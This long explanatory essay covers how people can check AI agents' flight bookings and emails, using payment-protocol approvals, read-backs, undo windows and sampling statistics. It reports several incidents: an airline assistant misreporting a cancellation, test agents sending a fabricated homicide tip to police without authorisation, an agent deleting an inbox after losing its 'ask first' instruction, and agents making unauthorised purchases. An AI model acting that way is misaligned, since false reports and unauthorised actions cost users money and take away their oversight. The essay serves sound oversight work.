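The request for the week in Japan gave exact departure and return times, seven sights, a date for one of them and a maximum hotel price. The agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could step in, the share of correct trips rose from 3–6% to only 22–23%. If the agent made this mistake equally often in every group, people who could step in corrected slightly fewer than one in five wrong trips. More people may have noticed the mistake but failed to correct it.

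Many participants who could approve the agent's steps but not edit its plan trusted it when the trip was wrong. He et al. asked participants whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome, and 62% of this group misjudged it. Only 23% of the group had a correct trip, so at most 23% could have wrongly distrusted the agent. At least 39% must therefore have trusted a wrong trip.

Editing plans had mixed results. The currency exchange plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. About one in nine of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions. The alarm plan was already correct, and some people made it worse. Editing also slightly lowered the average quality of the plans for the flight and the trip to Japan.

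The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, so we can learn little about current agents from its error rate. The results are more useful as evidence about people, who missed a mismatch they could have found by comparing the agent's choice with the request. They had little to lose because the trips were simulated and each correct result earned them a bonus of only £0.05. Someone spending her own $400 might check more carefully, though she may also be busy with something else.

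In 48.9% of the tasks that failed despite a good plan, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong value. A person who approves "book flight" because it is the right next step will miss such an error, so she has to check the values too.

### Where the values can change

A booking moves from search results to a fare, the passenger's details, any extras, the payment and a receipt. The examples in this table are invented.

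| Value | Where it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Search | The agent picks a cheaper airport 90 minutes from the client |
| Date | Search or choice of fare | The website moves to the next day because the first is sold out |
| Passenger name | Passenger details | A saved profile fills in the name of the traveller's husband |
| Baggage | Choice of fare or extras | The cheapest fare doesn't include her suitcase |
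| Total price | Extras or payment | A seat fee turns $400 into $438 |
| Refund terms | Choice of fare | The search showed a flexible fare, but the agent selected the basic one |

Some of these errors look almost right. AFAR, a travel magazine, gives the example of an agent that confuses two airport codes and buys a nonrefundable ticket to Lansing, Michigan (LAN) instead of Los Angeles (LAX). Showing the city with the code is safer because a reader who doesn't know the codes will still notice the wrong city. Writing "Wednesday 10 March" instead of "10/3" also makes errors easier to notice, and even simple software can detect a weekday that doesn't match the date.

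Refund terms are harder to check because a "refundable" ticket can come with conditions. The Post Newspaper's *American Airlines delayed my flight, so I drove* (2026) describes how Michael Damarino booked refundable tickets through Expedia, missed his connection after a delay, and drove the last 100 miles in a rental car. Because he hadn't cancelled the second flight before it left, the airline treated him as a no-show. It called his ticket nonrefundable and offered him a flight credit, changing its decision only after the newspaper's columnist contacted Expedia.

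Expedia and American Airlines each told Damarino to talk to the other. No AI agent was involved, but one that booked through a travel website could leave its user in the same position. Before approving a fare, the traveller needs to know the cancellation deadline and which company would issue a refund.

Her agent's mistaken purchase also doesn't by itself entitle her to a refund under the US rules that AviationPros' *You Were Caught up in the FAA Airport Chaos* summarises. A passenger with a nonrefundable ticket can get her money back if the airline cancels the flight, or if it significantly delays or changes the flight and she decides not to travel. A significant delay is at least three hours on a domestic flight and six on an international one.

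### Reading the values back

A pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction, such as a new altitude, and the controller listens for mistakes. This check, called a read-back, works because the controller knows which altitude is correct.

An agent can read a booking back to its user in the same way. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, requires this when the user won't be present to pay. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent "must repeat back" its interpretation of what the user wants to buy. The user then confirms this by proving her identity, for example with a fingerprint.

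One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. If the agent reads back "two tickets, at most $1,000", the user can tell whether it understood the number and the price. Reading back "close to the main stage" is less useful, because the user and the agent may have different rows in mind and would find out only after the purchase. It would be better for the agent to name the rows. AP2 also lets a seller ask the user to come back and confirm if the request is too vague.

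The traveller is in the controller's position only if she knows the day from the client's own message. If she has read only the agent's summary, "a flight on Tuesday 9 March" will sound right to her even if the client asked for a different day.

A read-back before the search can reveal that the agent misunderstood her, but it can't show which fare the agent will select 20 minutes later. She needs a second read-back just before the payment, with values from the airline's checkout page.

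### Approval that covers only what the user saw

AP2 shows how software can make an approval lapse when the price or another value changes. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that will develop it further. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, buying a flight with the traveller present would work like this:

1. The airline prepares a checkout with the flight and the price, and signs it digitally. The signature lets others verify that the checkout came from the airline and that nobody has altered it.
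2. Software computes a hash of the signed checkout. This is a short code that works like a fingerprint, because changing a single digit of the price produces a different hash.
3. The traveller sees the checkout on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software without a language model, and approves it there.
4. Her approval creates two signed records, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what she is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the method of payment. Both contain the hash.
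5. The airline compares the Checkout Mandate with its current checkout, and the payment companies check the Payment Mandate. If something doesn't match, they have to reject the purchase.

Suppose the traveller approves a fare of $400 and the airline then raises it to $430. The airline has to issue a new checkout with a new hash, so her old approval no longer matches it. The agent can't decide that $430 is close enough. The Payment Mandate states the amount in whole cents, here 40000, so software can compare it exactly.

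The rules are looser if the traveller won't be there for the payment. She signs conditions, such as which sellers and items she accepts and how much she will pay. When the agent finds a match, the agent itself signs the specific purchase, and the seller and payment companies check it against her conditions. AP2 recommends that this kind of approval expire as soon as the task allows, and the one in its sample code lasts an hour.

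The traveller's protection then depends on which conditions she can set. Version 0.2 of AP2 defines conditions for the seller, the items, the amount and the payment date, among others, but none for refund terms. A sample from an earlier version included a field for whether the purchase had to be refundable. Developers can add a refund condition themselves. If they don't, an agent could stay within a $400 limit and still buy a fare that she can't cancel, unless her list of acceptable items rules it out.

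Like Mastercard's check in the earlier demonstration, a matching hash doesn't prove that the purchase was right. If the traveller approves the Tuesday flight, AP2 also leaves strong evidence that she agreed to it.

### How two agents paused

Many current agents book flights by clicking through an airline's or travel company's website instead of using such a protocol, so the user has to rely on the agent to stop at the right moment. In November 2026, a writer for AFAR tried two agents on a nonstop trip from Washington, D.C., to Cancún.

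Google's Gemini agent took 21 minutes to find a flight for $767. It stopped at the passenger details page, filled in the form with information the writer typed into the chat, and stopped again to ask whether to complete the purchase. Meta's Muse took three minutes and found a cheaper fare. It explained the advantages of different flights and asked whether the writer was ready to book. If so, the writer was to provide passport, contact and frequent-flyer details. It said payment would go through Stripe, a payment company that keeps the card number from the AI.

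Both agents therefore asked before spending money, which fits the high scores OpenAI gave its own models on payments. But only one writer tested them, on one route, and the agent that reportedly bought a bikini with store credit shows that agents don't always hold back when asked to.

If Muse asks "ready to book?" before it has the passport details, the user's "yes" can't confirm the spelling of her name. She would need to check the completed booking too. The article doesn't describe this second check, although Muse may offer one once it has the details.

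Gemini's approval request could have been accurate in every detail and still led to a poor purchase. Google's AI Mode, which searches but doesn't book, found a fare $138 lower in less than ten seconds. An approval request shows only the option the agent chose, so the user should also run a quick search of her own before approving an expensive ticket.

Tests of booking agents can also miss wrong values. The consulting firm Bain tried several tools with airlines and travel websites, and counted a booking as successful if the tool reached the payment page. The invented traveller's Tuesday flight would count as a success by that measure.

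### Checking the airline's record

After paying, the traveller should check the booking with the airline itself. A case from August 2026 shows why she shouldn't rely on an AI assistant's confirmation, even from the airline's own assistant. View from the Wing, a blog about air travel, reports that a Delta passenger, Colleen McCarthy, had booked a round trip between New York and Los Angeles with frequent-flyer miles. She wanted to cancel the outbound flight and keep the flight home. Delta's AI assistant, Concierge, told her that it had cancelled the outbound flight and that the flight home "remains booked".

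The refund record McCarthy posted lists both flights. Delta had returned all 32,400 miles and the full $11.20 in taxes. She says customer service told her it couldn't help and expected her to pay almost twice as much for a one-way flight home. The blog quotes no reply from Delta, so the only sources for this account are McCarthy's post and the documents she shared.

View from the Wing suggests that Concierge described what McCarthy had asked for without checking what Delta's systems had done. When two flights are on one ticket, removing the first may require a new ticket at a new price. The assistant or the systems behind it may have cancelled the whole ticket instead. This is the blogger's guess, but it would explain why the message didn't match the refund record.

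People make the same mistake. The blog also describes a Delta employee who voided a passenger's whole ticket while changing part of it, and a Virgin Atlantic employee who cancelled a reader's business-class booking without permission. A second check is therefore worthwhile whether a person or an AI agent changed the booking.

The traveller should look up the reservation herself on the airline's website or app, without using the agent's message or a link it provides. She should compare the six values in the earlier table with what she wanted and check that the airline has issued a ticket, because a reservation can exist without one. If the booking was changed, she should also check the parts that were supposed to stay the same. McCarthy's outbound flight was cancelled, as she had asked, so checking that flight alone would have found nothing wrong.

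The check takes about a minute, or $0.50 of her time, so it is worth making if it saves her from losing a $400 fare more than once in 800 bookings. It is worth more if she does it immediately, while she may still be able to cancel without charge or, if someone has cancelled her flight by mistake, get the seat back.

### An airline that refuses agents' bookings

An airline that doesn't accept agents may not honour even a correct booking. United announced a ban on agent bookings on 11 November 2026. According to Travel Noire, the new contract applies to assistants that work under a traveller's supervision as well as agents that act alone, and it also covers bookings through travel agencies and other websites. A passenger who approved every detail could still lose her reservation. United will honour bookings that agents made before 11 November.

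United gave security as one reason for banning AI agents from booking flights. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* quotes its warning that sharing account credentials with outside assistants "can expose sensitive information" and that the assistants may buy things, change accounts or spend miles unintentionally. The other reason was regulation, because passengers have to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no prohibited items such as explosives, and United says a person has to do this.

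The security argument is strongest against agents that log in with a customer's password, and weaker against those that never receive her password or card number. The point about baggage is sound, because only the traveller knows what she packed. But she declares this at check-in, so it can't justify banning agents from booking.

United also has a commercial motive. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying "I don't want to create another middleman". Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United wants to avoid paying for a surge in bot searches. The stated risks may still be real, but a ban that includes supervised assistants protects United's direct relationship with its customers as well as their accounts.

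Companies in other industries also disagree about whether to accept agents. Amazon has blocked Muse while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. A user should check whether a seller accepts her agent before the agent starts, since an approval request may not include this information.

A traveller can also let the agent search and then buy the ticket herself. United still allows customers to plan trips with AI as long as the tool doesn't enter its website or app without permission. It advises them to review the flight details on its website, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*. Delta and Southwest let approved agents help with a booking if the traveller signs in and completes the checkout with the airline. She then sees the final booking details on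 the airline's page before she pays.

### Who bears the loss

If a wrong booking goes through and the airline won't refund it, someone has to bear the cost. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it on an unauthorised bet. Lichtenberg writes that, for now, nobody has to pay the user back. That is too broad as a general rule, because whether anyone has to pay depends largely on whose agent made the mistake.

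A customer has a better argument if the agent belonged to the seller. According to View from the Wing, Air Canada once suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal called this "remarkable" and held the airline responsible for the information on its website. McCarthy could argue that Delta is similarly responsible for its assistant. But the Canadian decision doesn't bind American courts, and it concerned wrong information, whereas McCarthy lost a flight.

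It is harder to recover the money if the traveller's own agent made the mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Someone who made a mistake may be able to get out of a contract if all of the following are true:

- The mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract.
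- It had a material effect that harmed her.
- She doesn't bear the risk of such a mistake.
- The other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning extremely unfair.

The invented traveller would probably fail the last test. An airline has no reason to suspect that a passenger who books a Tuesday flight has a meeting on Wednesday, and holding her to a $400 fare would hardly be unconscionable. She would have a stronger case if her agent had bought 40 seats in her name on the same flight, because the airline could have noticed the mistake. She may also bear the risk of a mistake under the terms she accepted from the airline or the agent's developer.

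In many disputes, it will be hard to prove what the user allowed. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop's record shows an order from her account, the payment company's shows a charge and the agent company's shows her instruction. All three records can be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The shop may have accepted the order because she gave the agent general access to her account weeks earlier.

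Luitel proposes that every company involved record the same reference number for the task, and that the shop check the user's limits before taking money. AP2 provides part of this, because its mandates can show what the user approved. But it doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the records. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the final charge across all the companies.

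Better records would help the person who never approved the shirt more than the traveller who approved the wrong flight, since every record would show that she agreed to it. United has said its website will direct customers to assistance if an agent takes an unintended action, according to Yeni Şafak's *United Airlines restricts third-party AI agents over data risks*, but that assistance may not include a refund.

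A traveller deciding how carefully to check a nonrefundable ticket should count the whole fare as her possible loss. She should also keep her original instruction, the approval request and the airline's receipt. If the agent bought something she had told it not to buy, the instruction may be her best evidence, and unless she saves a copy, the agent's developer might have the only one.

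## Reading an email before it is sent

The traveller now has a seat on a Wednesday flight, and her agent has drafted an email telling the client when she will land. A mistake in the email will probably do less harm than a wrong ticket, but she can't cancel an email after it is sent, as she could a ticket during its free cancellation period.

An error in an email's recipient line can do more harm than one in the text. A second email can correct a wrong landing time sent to the right person, but it helps much less if a stranger received the user's travel plans, because the user can only ask the stranger to delete them. Some workplace systems can withdraw a message from a colleague's mailbox, but not from a client's.

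The email also goes out in the traveller's name. If the agent writes "we would be happy to pay for your hotel", the client has no reason to suspect that the traveller never offered this.

### How often messages go to the wrong person

The best official figures come from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which receives organisations' reports of personal data breaches. The ICO's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) counts 12,412 reports in the year to March 2025. In just over 18% of them, or about 2,200, someone had emailed, posted or faxed personal information to the wrong person, which made this the most common type of incident. According to the ICO's *Performance overview*, organisations reported 17,431 breaches in the following year. If the share stayed the same, about 3,100 of those involved information sent to the wrong person.

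In the first quarter of 2024, 18% of 2,970 incidents, or about 535, involved data emailed to the wrong recipient, according to ICO data cited by the law firm Chubb Bulleid. *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*, from Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA, reports that misdirected emails were again the most common type of breach in Guernsey in the first quarter of 2026.

The ICO (2024) cautions that its data includes only incidents that organisations discovered and reported, and that it assigns each incident a single best-fit type. A sender who never notices the wrong address reports nothing, so the true number is presumably higher. Nobody knows how many emails the organisations sent, so we can't calculate how likely any one email is to go to the wrong address. The figures also don't show whether agents misdirect more or fewer emails than people do.

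The harm varies widely. Half of the incidents in early 2024 affected the data of fewer than ten people. But Slaughter and May's *You've been warned* argues that breaches without a cyberattack are often more harmful to individuals, and gives the example of the Ministry of Defence's accidental disclosure of data from an Afghan relocation programme. The ICO's *Objective 1* says thousands of vulnerable people were at risk. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how carefully someone should check a particular email, which depends on what the email contains and who could receive it.

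### Recipients first, tone last

Someone who starts reading at the greeting may never look at the recipient line. The following table lists the parts of a draft roughly by how much harm an error in each can do, most harmful first.

| Part of the draft | What software can check | What the sender has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | An outside or new address, or a reply to a long list of people | Whether this is the right Maria |
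| Attachments and quoted history | A mention of an attachment when there is no file, or old messages that a new recipient would see | Whether the file is the right version, and who may read the old messages |
| Promises and dates | A weekday that doesn't match the date, or a clash with her calendar | Whether she is willing to do what the draft offers |
| Facts | A flight time that differs from the reservation | Whether the draft is right about what someone told her by phone |
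| Tone | Spelling, and perhaps a rude phrase | How this client will take a joke |

A warning about outside recipients is easy to build but also easy to ignore. Suppose one outside email in 1,000 goes to the wrong person. A warning on every outside email would be needless 999 times in 1,000. Now suppose only 20 of those 1,000 emails go to new addresses, and half of all misdirected emails do. A warning limited to new addresses would be right about once in 40 times. People are more likely to read such a warning, but it misses the half of misdirected emails that go to someone the sender has written to before.

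An agent may have the right address but be wrong about who is reading. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a test in which Tse and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages sent to a clinic by patients aged 12 to 17 and by people acting for them, such as parents. The model recognised 76% of the messages that someone else had written on the patient's behalf. In fewer than 1% of cases, it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for, but even one such reply to a parent may matter a great deal to a teenager.

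Quoted history is easy to overlook because it sits below the signature. If the traveller once forwarded the client's thread to her manager with a note about how much they could pay, a reply to the client from that branch may include the note. She should scroll to the bottom of the draft and open the attached file from the draft itself, since the copy on her computer may be a different version.

Promises in an email often look like politeness. "Happy to", "of course" and "as agreed" can each commit the user to something, and no other document will show whether she wants to make that commitment. Facts are easier to check because she can compare them with their source, as she would with a summary.

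Tone comes last because mistakes in it usually do the least harm, although in a letter of condolence it may matter more than anything except sending it to the right person. People also notice tone without trying. Someone who has softened the greeting and removed an exclamation mark may feel that she has checked the email, even though she hasn't yet compared any of it with the thread.

### Checking your own words and a machine's

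Many people find it hard to see mistakes in their own writing, possibly because they remember what they wrote and so read what they expect to see. Burgoyne, Saba-Sadiya and colleagues (2022) tested this in two eye-tracking experiments. In the first, people proofread their own writing about as well as other people's. In the second, the researchers had people study their own text to make them overfamiliar with it, so any disadvantage may depend on knowing a text unusually well.

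Familiarity can also help. In *Proofreading familiar text*, readers found spelling errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a particular letter in an essay they had written and in one by somebody else, and missed it less often in their own.

These two results are of limited use for checking an agent's email because they concern spelling and single letters, and language models rarely misspell words.

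People probably find a machine's draft easier to check for wording than their own, but harder to check for content. The traveller doesn't remember the agent's sentences, so an odd phrase may stand out. But if she had written the email herself, she would have had to look up her landing time, decide whom to copy in and choose what to offer, and so would have checked each detail without thinking of it as checking. When she reads the agent's draft, a wrong landing time can get past her if it looks plausible. This is an inference from how the two tasks differ, because the experiments did not include machine drafts.

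Before reading the email, she can list what it needs to include, which here is the day, the landing time and a question about the address. As with a summary, this recovers part of the lost check.

Younger and older adults found errors equally well in *Metacognition and proofreading* (2019), and both groups were overconfident about their performance.

### How much people edit AI drafts

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients, and researchers can compare each draft with what the clinician sent. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study from 2025, covers 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft for 529 of them and from a blank reply for the rest. Only 227 of the 529 kept more than a tenth of the draft's text, so about three-quarters of all the replies contained little or nothing from the draft.

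Other hospitals had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In real use, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly all of them needed edits before sending. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

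People edit AI drafts for many reasons, so this much editing doesn't necessarily show that they check the drafts carefully. In an example from the Dutch study, the AI draft told a patient to wait until norovirus could no longer be in their stool, up to three weeks after the symptoms, before sending a sample. The clinician named the test the patient was about to take, advised waiting four weeks and added some sympathy about the stomach flu. Only the extra week could affect the test. Yet edit distance, a common measure that counts the changes between a draft and the final text, gives the sympathy more weight because it takes more words.

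Neither edit distance nor message length measures how many errors people let through. To measure that, researchers would need to plant errors in the drafts or have a second clinician compare the sent messages with the patients' records. An office worker with a more fluent agent may well edit less than these clinicians did. The clinicians had medical training and a professional duty to the patient, and many of the drafts came from older models such as GPT-4.

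*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study, shows another risk of sending a draft unread. One draft, which a physician cut from 103 words to 59, had ended by saying that a named employee had "reviewed and edited" the message. The patient would have been told this even if the physician had sent the draft without reading it.

A sentence that the client doesn't need can still contain a wrong fact or an unwanted promise, and deleting it takes less time than verifying it.

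### The undo window

An undo window is a delay after a command during which the user can still cancel it. For years, Gmail has let people choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds for outgoing email. It holds the message during that time and can't retrieve it afterwards.

A 30-second delay after clicking "send" helps with errors that people notice just as they click, such as a forgotten attachment. An error that the sender has already read past will get through unless she reads the email again, and she has time to reread about 120 words if she starts immediately. The delay doesn't help if she goes straight back to other work.

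The 30-second window helps even less when an agent sends the email while its user is busy. Suppose she looks at her phone every ten minutes and the agent sends at a random moment. She has a 5% chance of looking within the 30 seconds. If she catches 60% of errors when she looks, she stops 3% of all errors. With a ten-minute delay, she could see every email before it left.

If an agent sends email through its own connection to the mailbox, the delay may not apply. The user can check by having the agent send her an email and seeing how quickly it arrives.

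### Drafting, approving or delaying

An agent can leave a draft for its user to send, send the email once she approves it, or send it after a delay unless she stops it. Suppose 3% of its emails contain an error that matters, each such error costs $100 if the email is sent, and the user catches 60% of these errors with a one-minute check that takes $0.50 of her time. Opening the mailbox to send a draft herself takes another 15 seconds.

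| Arrangement | If the user does nothing | Average cost per email |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends immediately | The email goes out | $3.00 |
| It only drafts, and she checks and sends | The email waits | $1.83 |
| It sends after she checks and approves | The email waits | $1.70 |
| It sends after ten minutes, and she checks half of the emails | The email goes out | $2.35 |
| It sends after 30 seconds, and she checks one in 20 | The email goes out | $2.94 |

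Drafting costs slightly more than approval here, but it may also catch more errors. The user sees the actual recipient line, attached file and quoted history in her mailbox, while an approval request may show only the agent's description of them. Drafting is the better choice if this raises the share of errors she catches by more than about four percentage points. She can also rewrite a sentence without explaining the change to the agent. However, she may forget the draft while the client waits for an answer.

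Delayed sending has no advantage in this calculation. Each check saves $1.30 on average after subtracting its cost, so she should check every email, and requiring her approval prevents any from being sent unchecked. If checking weren't worth the time, the agent could just as well send emails immediately.

Sending an email automatically after a delay makes more sense when a late email would also do harm. If the traveller is stuck in a tunnel, a note telling her colleagues that she will be late should go out even if she can't approve it. A delay can also work if she can tell from a list of outgoing messages which ones to read in full. She might let notes to three close colleagues go after ten minutes, but read anything addressed to somebody new before it is sent.

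The first two arrangements depend on the agent being unable to send emails by itself. Egbon (2026) warns in *Claude can help manage your email inbox* that letting Anthropic's Claude send emails without approval could create problems. Withholding the send command is safer than writing "ask me first" in a chat, because the agent can lose that instruction. OpenClaw did so before it deleted an inbox, according to its user in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

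### Messages that nobody approved

There are few well-documented cases of an agent emailing someone from a user's mailbox without approval. The closest reliable case did not involve a user's mailbox. Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* relays a report by Anthropic that agents it was testing submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police without authorisation.

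In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* described a Reddit post whose writer said that ChatGPT had found FBI contacts in a linked Gmail account and emailed them unasked. The post has since disappeared, and the newspaper could not verify it. In the screenshots, ChatGPT appears to admit emailing the FBI, but a language model can generate such an admission even if it sent nothing. The user could have settled the question by checking the mailbox's sent folder, which other people can't see.

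Anyone who gives an agent access to her mailbox can check the sent folder once a day for messages she doesn't recognise. She may find an unapproved email early enough to warn the recipient. An agent with full access could also delete a sent message, so finding no unfamiliar messages doesn't prove that the agent sent none.

### The traveller's email

Suppose the traveller bought the Wednesday ticket herself, on the airline's website, while her agent kept working from its old summary. It drafts this reply to the client:

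> Thank you for your message. I look forward to meeting you on Tuesday. My flight lands at 07:10. The contract is attached, and we are happy to accept the changes your lawyers asked for.

The draft email is friendly and contains no spelling mistakes. The reviewer opens the client's thread and the airline's reservation beside the draft and checks each part of it in order.

| Part of the draft | What she compares it with | What she finds |
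|---|---|---|
| The client, with the client's colleague copied in | The client's newest message | Both are right, because the client copied in the colleague herself |
| Quoted history | Her own judgement, after scrolling down | Her note to her manager that they could pay 10% more |
| "The contract is attached" | The list of attachments | There is no file |
| "Happy to accept the changes" | What she has decided | She hasn't decided yet |
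| "Tuesday" | The newest message and the reservation | Both give Wednesday 10 March |
| "Lands at 07:10" | The reservation | The flight departs at 07:10 and lands at 08:25 |

Software could have caught the missing file and, with access to the reservation, the two wrong details about the flight. It could have warned her about the quoted note, but only she could recognise how much damage it would do. Only she could know that she had not accepted the lawyers' changes.

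The thread also reveals something the draft left out. Nobody had answered the client's question about Wednesday, and the traveller still doesn't know where the meeting is. She deletes the draft and writes a shorter one:

> Wednesday 10 March at 10 am works for me. My flight lands at 08:25. Could you send me the address?

The sender starts the email as a reply to the client's newest message, so that her note to her manager is not included. The mail program has filled in the recipients again, so she rereads them before she clicks "send".

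## Spot-checking when there is too much to read

The traveller needed a few minutes to compare one email with the client's thread and her reservation. Someone whose agent sorts 200 emails a week would need more than three hours to check each one for even a minute. They can check a sample instead and use the results to decide how far to trust the rest.

### When a sample is enough

Spot-checking suits an agent that produces many similar outputs, as long as a single error does little harm and someone can still correct it. Sorting mail usually meets these conditions. If a user finds that the agent has archived a supplier's reminder, she can move it back, then search for other supplier reminders and restore any that weren't in her sample.

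Sampling is unsuitable for checking a single payment or a non-refundable ticket, because knowing the agent's average error rate won't recover the money if that one is wrong. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter that covers billing records as well as factory parts, points out that a company can be sure of every item only by inspecting all of them. Even a full inspection works only if the inspector notices the faults.

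The chapter defines a batch as items that accumulate under uniform conditions. For an agent, that means one kind of task and one version of the model. Finding no errors in a sample of emails the agent sorted is therefore poor evidence that its summaries are accurate.

### How many outputs to check

Checking one randomly chosen output reveals an error with probability e × d, the agent's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer catches. It reveals nothing with probability 1 − e × d. If the errors are independent, the chance that n checks all reveal nothing is (1 − e × d)^n. The chance of catching at least one error is the remainder:

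1 − (1 − e × d)^n

The next table applies the formula to an agent that gets 2% of its outputs wrong.

| Outputs checked | Chance of catching an error, d = 1 | Chance of catching an error, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 149 | 95% | 78% |
| 299 | 99.8% | 95% |

If 2% of an agent's outputs contain an error, a reviewer who catches every error needs to check 149 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a reviewer who catches only half of the errors needs to check 299. Skimming 300 emails is therefore no better than reading 150 carefully if skimming misses half the errors.

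The formula works for a continuing stream of outputs. In a closed batch of 200 with exactly four errors, 105 perfect checks are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one, but on average they would catch only about two of the four. Errors can also come in clusters, for example when the agent misreads every invoice from one company, and a sample may then miss the whole cluster.

A reviewer who finds no errors in n outputs can use the formula to set an upper limit on the agent's error rate, e. If she catches every error, she solves (1 − e)^n = 0.05 to find the error rate that would give her only a 5% chance of seeing no errors. The answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 150 outputs with no errors found, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. If she catches only half of the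 errors, she also divides by her detection rate, d = 0.5, and the limit rises to about 4%.

Someone who stops checking after ten clean outputs has ruled out only a very bad agent. The rule of three is only rough for such a small number, but the exact calculation still gives an upper limit of 26% on the error rate.

### Choosing the sample

Estimating an agent's error rate from a spot-check requires a random sample. People who pick for themselves may choose short emails because they are quick to check, or the ones at the top of the list, which may all be newsletters on a Monday morning. Either choice can make the agent look better than it is. Picking suspicious emails is a good way to find errors, but it makes the agent look worse than it is. The agent shouldn't pick the sample either, since it may choose emails that it found easy. A reviewer can use a spreadsheet to give every email a random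 number, then check the 20 with the lowest numbers.

Checking an email is more useful when an error in it would do more harm, so she should group the emails by what is at stake and sample at random within each group, checking a larger share of the groups with higher stakes.

Suppose 40 of the 200 emails involve money or deadlines, the other 160 are routine, and the agent sorts 2% of each group wrongly. She takes 30 seconds to read an email, or $0.25 of her time, and catches 90% of the errors among those she reads.

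| | Routine mail | Money or deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in the week | 160 | 40 |
| Loss from an error | $2 | $100 |
| Average saving per check | $0.04 | $1.80 |
| Emails she checks | 20, at random | All 40 |
| Time | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

She should read all 40 important emails, because each check saves about seven times what it costs. Checking a routine email costs more than it saves, but she reads 20 of them anyway to find out whether the agent is still reliable. If she spent the same half hour on 60 emails drawn at random from all 200, she would read only 12 of the 40 important ones on average.

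The agent should not decide which emails are important. If it misreads an invoice as an advertisement, it will put the invoice in the routine group, where the user is least likely to see it. Ordinary software can sort the emails instead by looking for currency signs, known clients and words such as "invoice" or "due". Some important emails will still end up in the routine group, and checking a random sample of that group is the user's only chance of catching them.

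If a week of routine emails contains no errors, the agent's error rate is probably below roughly 15%. After eight such weeks, or 160 emails, it is probably below about 2%, provided that the agent hasn't changed during that time.

If she finds errors, she has to allow for having checked the two groups at different rates. Say she finds four in the 40 important emails and one in the 20 routine ones. The routine sample suggests about eight errors in all 160 routine emails, which makes 12 for the whole week, or 6%. Dividing her five errors by the 60 emails she read would give 8%, which is too high because she read a larger share of the important emails, where errors were more common. The 6% is uncertain, since one error in 20 fits a true rate among routine emails anywhere from less than 1% to about 25%.

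### More checks after an error, fewer after a clean run

Manufacturers have long adjusted their inspections to a supplier's record. In skip-lot sampling, which Harold Dodge introduced in 1955, inspectors skip some batches once enough earlier ones have passed. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (Perry, 1990) evaluates such plans partly by how long they take to detect a sudden change in quality.

A person with an agent could use a similar rule for routine mail:

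1. Check every email until 30 in a row are clean.
2. Then check one in four at random. After another 30 clean checks, go down to one in eight, but no lower.
3. After an error that matters, go back to the first step and search the unchecked emails for the same mistake.
4. Also go back to the first step when the developer updates the agent or the kind of mail changes.

The numbers are a matter of judgement. If the checker catches every error, an agent that gets 10% of its emails wrong has only a 4% chance of passing the first step on its first attempt. An agent that gets 2% wrong has a 55% chance, so the step filters out bad agents but doesn't prove that the agents that pass are good.

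The larger the share of emails a user checks, the fewer errors get through, on average, before she catches one. If she checks a share s of the emails and notices an error in a checked email with probability d, she catches any given error with probability s × d, so on average 1/(s × d) − 1 errors get through first. The agent's error rate affects only how long it takes her to catch one.

| Emails checked | Errors missed before the first catch, d = 1 | Errors missed before the first catch, d = 0.5 |
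|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 |
| One in four | 3 | 7 |
| One in eight | 7 | 15 |

If seven misfiled newsletters don't bother her, one in eight is enough. If seven misfiled invoices would, she shouldn't be sampling invoices.

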